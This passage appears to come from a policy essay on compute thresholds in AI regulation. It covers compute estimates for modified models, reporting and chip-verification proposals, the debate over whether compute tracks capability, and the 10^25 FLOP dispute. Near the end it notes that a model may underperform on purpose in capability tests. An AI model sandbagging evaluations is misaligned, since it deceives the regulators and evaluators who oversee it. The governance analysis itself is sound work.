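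The compute used to pre-train Qwen3.5-397B can be roughly estimated. The Decoder reports that the model has 17 billion active parameters. The number of training tokens is less certain. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on another language model, assumes that Qwen3.5 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, as the earlier Qwen3 was, but warns that the true number may be higher. *ÜberWeb* (2026) also uses 36 trillion for Qwen3. At six operations per active parameter per token, these figures give about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, one third of which is 1.2 × 10^24.

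Thomson-1.0-Large is well below that threshold, at about one eighth of the original compute. It would cross the threshold only if Alibaba had trained Qwen3.5 on fewer than about 13.5 trillion tokens. A larger token count, or any reinforcement learning that Alibaba did, would put Thomson-1.0-Large further below it.

Without an estimate of Qwen3.5's training compute, the answer could be the opposite. If Qwen3.5 does not pose systemic risk, the fallback threshold is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the modification used 14 times that much. Thomson Reuters would then be a provider because it knew less about the original model, even though the modification was the same. The guidelines allow the fallback only when the modifier cannot make an estimate, so the one-third comparison seems correct here.

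The underlying test is whether the model changed significantly, so the indicator alone is not decisive. Chen and colleagues claim that their training produced gains comparable to those of several successive model generations. The average benchmark score they report rose from 73.0 to 78.5. The Commission could reasonably ask whether that is a significant change in capability, whatever share of the compute the training used.

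Chen and colleagues also compare their 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP directly with the 10^25 threshold and conclude that the stricter rules do not apply. The Commission's annex, however, includes the compute used to produce any existing parameters that a developer starts from. On the estimate above, the combined total is about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so the conclusion probably holds, but it depends on a figure missing from the report. The total would reach 10^25 only if Alibaba had used more than about 93 trillion tokens in pre-training.

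The utilisation figures also need checking. Chen and colleagues assume 85% for continued pre-training, based on measurements from their smaller model, but large runs typically achieve 30–50%. EngGPT2's pre-training achieved 21%. A uniform 30% would cut Thomson's total by more than half. The report names the architecture method as an independent check but gives no result. None of this affects the one-third test, because even at 100% utilisation the chips could have performed only 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

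### Proposals for fuller reports

Casper and colleagues want every developer to produce an auditable report with an entry for each activity in data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning and testing. Each entry would state the activity's purpose, any open resources it relied on, whether it served only to reduce risk, what the developer had to estimate, and how it calculated the compute and cost. Chen and colleagues' table, which gives the chips, hours and utilisation for each stage, is already close to this.

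Itemised reports are better than a single total mainly because a regulator could recalculate the total from them. If the law later changed to include teacher models, for example, the regulator could add that entry to the total without asking every company to start again. An itemised report would also have shown at once that Qwen3.5's compute was missing from Thomson's total. Casper and colleagues concede that such reports would take work and could expose sensitive information if regulators failed to protect them.

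Aguirre's proposals go further. *Keep the Future Human*'s "How to not build AGI", the chapter with his main policy plan, calls for reports on every model above 10^25 FLOP of total compute or 10^18 FLOP/s in operation (the peak speed of about 1,000 H100s). Developers would start with good-faith quarterly estimates. The standard would then rise until each model output carried cryptographic proof of the compute behind it.

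In the appendixes to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes a US register of all training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Whoever holds the chips would report the computation performed on them to the agency that keeps the register, and later to an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Training above 10^27 FLOP would be illegal unless governments agreed to lift the cap. Reports from chip holders would give the agency a source other than the developer, but not an independent one where a developer owns its data centres.

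A cap would give developers a stronger reason to under-report than a notification duty does, because crossing it would end the project rather than add paperwork. Aguirre's liability scheme would have a similar effect, because developers could avoid the strictest liability by supplying credible estimates that their compute is below a limit at least ten times lower than the cap. Both proposals therefore need better checks on reported compute than current law provides.

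The Future of Life Institute had made a similar proposal before it published Aguirre's essay. Its policy brief *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) recommended that governments regulate organisations' access to computing power.

### Checks from outside the company

The easiest check is to compare figures that the developer already has. Erben and colleagues would require providers to report both a hardware estimate and an architecture estimate, which normally agree within a factor of two. They suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. For DeepSeek-V3, that threshold would catch counting total parameters instead of active ones, which inflates the result 18 times, but not using the wrong peak speed, which doubles it. The Commission can already demand the inputs to both methods. Comparing the estimates is a good way to find mistakes, but it would often miss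 fraud, since a dishonest company could supply two sets of false figures that match.

Cloud providers could supply evidence that the developer does not control. In a 2023 proposal, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim called for US cloud companies to identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute, much as banks must identify theirs. The study by Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, describes what billing and performance records could add. Renting tens of thousands of chips with fast links between them for weeks suggests a large training run. The rented chip time also limits how much compute the run could have used.

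Cloud companies' rental records can show who had enough compute to cross a threshold, and whether a reported total is higher than the rented chips could have produced. They are weaker evidence that a reported total is too low, because the customer may have used the chips for something else. They also don't cover developers that own their data centres, and when a project uses several cloud companies, each company has records of only its own part.

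Much of the data needed to check reports already exists, so the obstacles are mostly legal. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand cloud records, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Executive Order 14110 directed US cloud companies to report foreign customers training highly capable models, but that mandate ended with the order. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud company for records to support their own reports.

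To help find undeclared training runs, regulators could map large clusters using company announcements, chip sales, electricity use and satellite images. The map would show who had the capacity to train a large model, but not whether they did so. Employees can provide some of the missing information, and both the AI Act and SB 53 protect people who report violations.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a more thorough scheme in 2023. Each AI chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model parameters held in its memory. The developer would keep a training transcript, a record of the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check that every fingerprint matched a declared run. They could also repeat short stretches of training to confirm that the transcript was genuine.

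Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips rather than every chip, because a large run leaves traces on many of them. Suppose an undeclared run used 10% of a company's chips and left a fingerprint on each. The chance that a random sample of n chips misses all of them is about 0.9^n, so sampling 44 chips would give a 99% chance of finding at least one. Smaller runs are harder to find. If the run used 1% of the chips, a 99% chance would take a sample of about 460 chips.

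If the scheme worked, it could confirm a declared total and reveal undeclared runs on the same chips. It would not cover chips missing from the inspectors' register, so Shavit also wanted to track chips from the factory onwards. The scheme also would not settle which computation belongs in the total. An inspector might confirm every operation used to train a teacher model and still need a rule on whether to count those operations.

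Aguirre writes that the relevant chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version of his controls, while Erben and colleagues say that the technology for Shavit's scheme does not yet exist. Both may be right, because existing chips have security features that can restrict which software runs on them, but Shavit's scheme also needs trustworthy logs, inspectors and the cooperation of chipmakers and governments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) reviewed the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical way to confirm that reported compute was accurate or that developers had disclosed all the relevant runs.

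## Whether the count still identifies the most capable models

Checking a reported total is useful only if the total identifies the models that regulators want to examine. Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* that it does so well enough for an initial screening. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

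### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler start from scaling laws, the measured relationships between training compute and a model's loss, or prediction error. More compute lowers the loss, a lower loss tends to bring more capability, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or it fails while widely used. None of these links is exact, so Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

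The other arguments for using compute are practical. It is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training, and cloud companies could check it without seeing a model's design. It is also hard to manipulate, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model.

Heim and Koessler therefore conclude that regulators should use a threshold to decide which models get closer scrutiny, not which safeguards they ultimately need. A crude measure should trigger light, reversible duties, such as notification and testing, and the test results should then determine the more burdensome ones. They compare this to US environmental regulation, where a contaminant has to exceed a set concentration before officials carry out a full risk assessment.

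Two of the practical premises are weaker than they seemed in 2024. The same project can fall above or below a threshold depending on which published counting rule is used, and no regulator yet has an independent technical way to check reported totals. Heim and Koessler also advised counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning used at most about 14% as much compute as pre-training in the large cases they knew of. Reinforcement learning has since exceeded that share, and the later Joint Research Centre study, which Heim co-wrote, counts it.

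### What Hooker's objections attack

Hooker mainly questions the link between compute and capability. Better data, training methods and network designs can make up for a smaller training run. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

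These comparisons are less damaging to compute thresholds than they appear. They rank models by parameters, but training compute also depends on the number of tokens, so training a small model on much more text can make up much of the difference in compute. Many of them also compare a new model with an older one. They show that a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, which is a problem for a fixed threshold, but not that compute is a poor guide to capability among models of the same age.

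The link between compute and capability also varies by type of model. Hooker points out that models covering many languages need more compute for the same performance in each one, while biological models need far less. Executive Order 14110 therefore set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, had already used six times that much compute without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid this threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

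Hooker complained that laws did not say how to count FLOP, which challenges the premise that compute is easy to measure. The European Commission's guidelines have since answered much of that complaint for Europe. Another objection is that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, so no government has justified setting its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler largely accept this uncertainty and see it as a reason to examine models, since regulators impose duties on models that might be dangerous.

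The reply that the threshold is a first filter works well when it catches a harmless model. The developer pays for some tests and, in the EU, can contest the presumption of systemic risk. The reply doesn't work for a dangerous model below the threshold, because nothing triggers the tests that would reveal the danger. The AI Act partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate such a model using other criteria, including its capabilities and number of users, but the Commission first has to find out about the model.

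Both sides had institutional ties to the question. Heim and Koessler worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Hooker led the research group at Cohere, a company that sells language models. Cohere presented the same concerns to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Effective compute adjusts a model's training compute for improvements in method. It is the compute developers would have needed to reach the same performance with the methods of an earlier reference date. If a model takes 10^25 FLOP to train, but reaching the same performance with the earlier methods would have taken 4 × 10^25 FLOP, its effective compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

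Suppose, for illustration, that methods improve threefold each year, so that each year the same performance takes a third as much compute. After three years, it takes 27 times less (3 × 3 × 3). A model just above a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP then performs like one that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. A developer could also use only 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to match the weakest model that the threshold originally covered, and would not have to notify anyone.

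| Assumed gain per year | Effective compute of a 10^25 FLOP model after three years | Compute needed to match the original 10^25 FLOP model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | 10^28 | 10^22 |

Whether a regulator should lower the threshold in response to such progress depends on what the threshold is for. In the threefold example, the EU would have to lower it to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to keep covering models of the same capability. Thomson Reuters used more than that just to modify Qwen3.5. The EU would have to raise the threshold to cover only the most advanced models, because the largest training runs keep growing. Heim and Koessler estimate that they grow by a factor of about four each year, or 64 over three years.

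The AI Act points towards the second aim. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and it requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, given factors such as algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency. Heim and Koessler suspect that the reference to hardware reflects a misunderstanding, because cheaper computation lets more companies reach 10^25 FLOP but does not change what a model trained with that much can do. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP in December 2026.

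A legal threshold set in effective compute would in principle stay at a constant level of performance. But a regulator would have to choose a reference model, a benchmark and a date, and each choice changes the result. For example, a model might need a quarter of the compute its predecessors needed to reach the same loss, but only a twentieth to reach the same programming score. Loss is smoother and easier to verify, while benchmarks are closer to practical use but easier to manipulate. The regulator would also have to specify when to test the model and whether it may write out its reasoning before answering.

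Epoch AI's answer to whether AI progress had accelerated also depended on the measure used. Several measures showed progress speeding up around when reasoning models arrived, but an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. An effective-compute rule tied to that benchmark would have missed the acceleration seen in the other measures.

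A developer can calculate raw FLOP from its plans, but it can measure effective compute only once it has a model to test. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using effective compute in companies' internal safety policies but not, for now, in regulation.

### Computation after training

Inference compute is the compute used to run a trained model. A developer or user can often get better answers by using more of it. The model can reason longer before answering, or it can write many answers from which a program chooses the best.

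A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to produce an answer of 1,000 tokens, counting two operations per parameter per token and leaving attention aside. Reasoning for 100,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^16 FLOP, and 100 such attempts take 2 × 10^18. The training total is the same in all three cases, although the third uses 10,000 times as much compute as the first to produce an answer.

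Hooker cites 2023 research estimating that a set of techniques applied after the main training run could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. On that estimate, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, could perform like an unimproved model trained with between 4.5 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a more extreme, hypothetical example, in which a system that relies on repeated sampling and longer reasoning needs only 10^24 FLOP of training to reach a capability that would otherwise take 10^26.

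Epoch AI's acceleration result is more recent, but it can't isolate the effect because developers scaled up inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and introduced reasoning at nearly the same time. Of these changes, only the additional reinforcement learning adds much to the training compute total.

Heim and Koessler make a good case that the count still identifies the most capable models when every developer adopts the same techniques. If all models improve by a similar factor, the ones with the most training compute remain the most capable, and a regulator can allow for the improvement by setting the threshold about ten times lower. They also cite evidence that some techniques work better on larger models. Their argument is weaker when users spend different amounts. Someone who pays for 100 long attempts on a smaller model may get better results than someone who asks a larger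 model once, and neither developer's training total reflects that.

Aguirre's appendixes to Keep the Future Human propose two further measures. Output compute is all the computation that could have affected a particular output, including the training of every model involved. The inference compute rate is the compute used to produce the next output divided by the time since the last one. The rate excludes training because training happens before the first output. Aguirre would prohibit any model that runs faster than 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, until governments agreed to lift the limit.

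A regulator would have to know which computations contributed to each output, how many operations they used and how long they took. For a single network running steadily, Aguirre approximates the rate by the speed of the whole cluster. This is reasonable when the cluster works on one problem, but most large clusters serve many unconnected users. If the 100-billion-parameter model writes 100 tokens per second for one user, it performs about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so 5 million such streams would have to contribute to the same output to reach the limit of 10^20 FLOP/s. The approximation could therefore put a busy chatbot service above the limit even though each conversation is far below it under the definition.

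The distinction is harder to draw for teams of AI agents that exchange messages. Each message can affect later ones, so under Aguirre's definition the agents' computation would be counted together, even if it runs in several data centres. This connection could not be identified from chip logs alone, partly because chips process requests from different users in batches. An estimate based on the chips' peak speed would also overstate the number of operations they perform when generating text.

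Measuring clusters is more practical than measuring outputs. Aguirre would require chips in any fast-linked cluster above 10^18 FLOP/s to get regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data about their activity. This would limit how much computation an operator could concentrate in one place, but a regulator still could not tell whether 1,000 chips were answering 1,000 questions or one. Ansari rates 20 ways of governing inference and finds commercial technology already in use for 15, but none that would be adequate against a state-level operator determined to evade it.

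### The dispute over 10^25

In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler placed the most advanced models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. They knew of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported training compute above 10^25 FLOP, and of a few more that outside estimates put above that level. Hooker found no deployed model above 10^26. By these accounts, 10^25 was a threshold for the leading models and 10^26 was a threshold for future ones.

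American lawmakers are now arguing over whether a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is too low. Quartz reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had published a framework asking Congress to require independent safety tests, with that compute threshold, and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases. Politico later obtained a confidential draft bill. Under the draft, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

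David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected that the compute threshold would cover too many companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes part of an October post in which he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold, and argued that large companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

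The figure of 10^27 is plausible, because fourfold annual growth would have raised the 2024 range to about 3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 by the end of 2026. Sacks is also right that 10^25 FLOP is no longer expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that this much computation cost $7 million, but they assumed unusually high utilisation. At 40% utilisation, it would have cost about $13 million. They cite a trend in which the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that trend has continued, the cost is now around $6 million, excluding staff and experiments.

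The argument for a threshold of 10^25 is that models have improved at every level of compute. A model trained with that much in 2026 is probably more capable than the ones that worried regulators in 2024, and Sacks's comparison with the largest current models doesn't show that such a model is safe. The EU already applies the same threshold, so companies that sell there have to count their training compute anyway. The draft also follows Heim and Koessler's two steps in one respect, since the government could not block a model based on training compute alone.

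The proposal's weak point is the cost of its first step, mandatory independent testing. Testing is a heavier duty than notification, and Heim and Koessler hold that stricter duties call for higher thresholds. A sensible compromise would be to require notification at 10^25 and independent tests only for developers with high revenue or models that do well on cheaper tests.

Safety advocates criticized the draft from the other side, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Their complaint is about the conditions for blocking a model, so moving the compute threshold would not resolve it.

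### Remedies

| Remedy | What it adds | What it costs | Can a developer apply it before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled revision | Corrects a threshold that is too high or too low | Regular work for officials, and less certainty for long projects | Yes, until the next revision |
| Threshold that moves automatically | Keeps pace without a new law | Coverage depends on what other companies do | Not reliably |
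| Cost or revenue test | Spares small developers | Misses capable models from companies with low spending or sales | Usually |
| Number of users | Finds models whose failures would affect many people | Misses stolen models and those used only inside a company | No |
| Capability evaluations | Measure something closer to risk | Expensive, hard to standardise and open to manipulation | No |

California law requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the state's definitions, including the 10^26 FLOP threshold and the $500 million revenue test, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition covers them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. All three considerations favour raw compute over effective compute. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature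 would have to enact. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned the state that lawmakers tend to leave revision mechanisms out of bills unless someone champions them, and noted that the final draft of SB 1047 had almost none.

Hooker prefers a threshold that adjusts to a percentile of the models released each year, based on an index of several measures instead of compute alone. Heim and Koessler mention a simpler version, set at one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. If the largest run is now 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26. One company's enormous run could then exempt all its rivals from regulation, even though their models had not changed. A percentile has a similar flaw, because it covers the same share of models regardless of how many are dangerous.

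Some bills use financial tests. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill with no compute threshold, which covers any organisation that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan federal proposal, would add a revenue test to the definition of a frontier developer. This would answer much of Sacks's objection. But dangerous models become cheaper to make as methods improve, so a financial test gets worse at finding risk for the same reason a fixed compute threshold does.

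The EU's AI Act already presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union has a high impact on the market, which is one of the criteria for designating it as a systemic risk. User numbers are a good guide to how far the effects of a failure would spread, but they don't indicate what a few malicious users could do with a little-known model.

Capability tests address Hooker's objections most directly, since they measure a model with its later improvements. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes Senator Warner's Secure AI Act, which defines frontier models by what they can do and also covers systems that combine several models. The bill would give the federal government access for testing but no power to forbid a release. Aguirre would base most duties on autonomy, generality and intelligence. A model strong in two of these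 would need registration before training, and one strong in all three would need advance approval of its safety plan. The compute limits would apply in addition to these duties.

Small changes in the wording of such tests can alter a model's score, a developer can choose favourable tests, and a model may underperform on purpose. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is also much harder than showing that it has one. Developers can't run these tests before training, when a regulator may already want security measures in place against theft. An easy early count of compute is still useful for deciding which models need those measures, provided that regulators can also order tests of models below the threshold.
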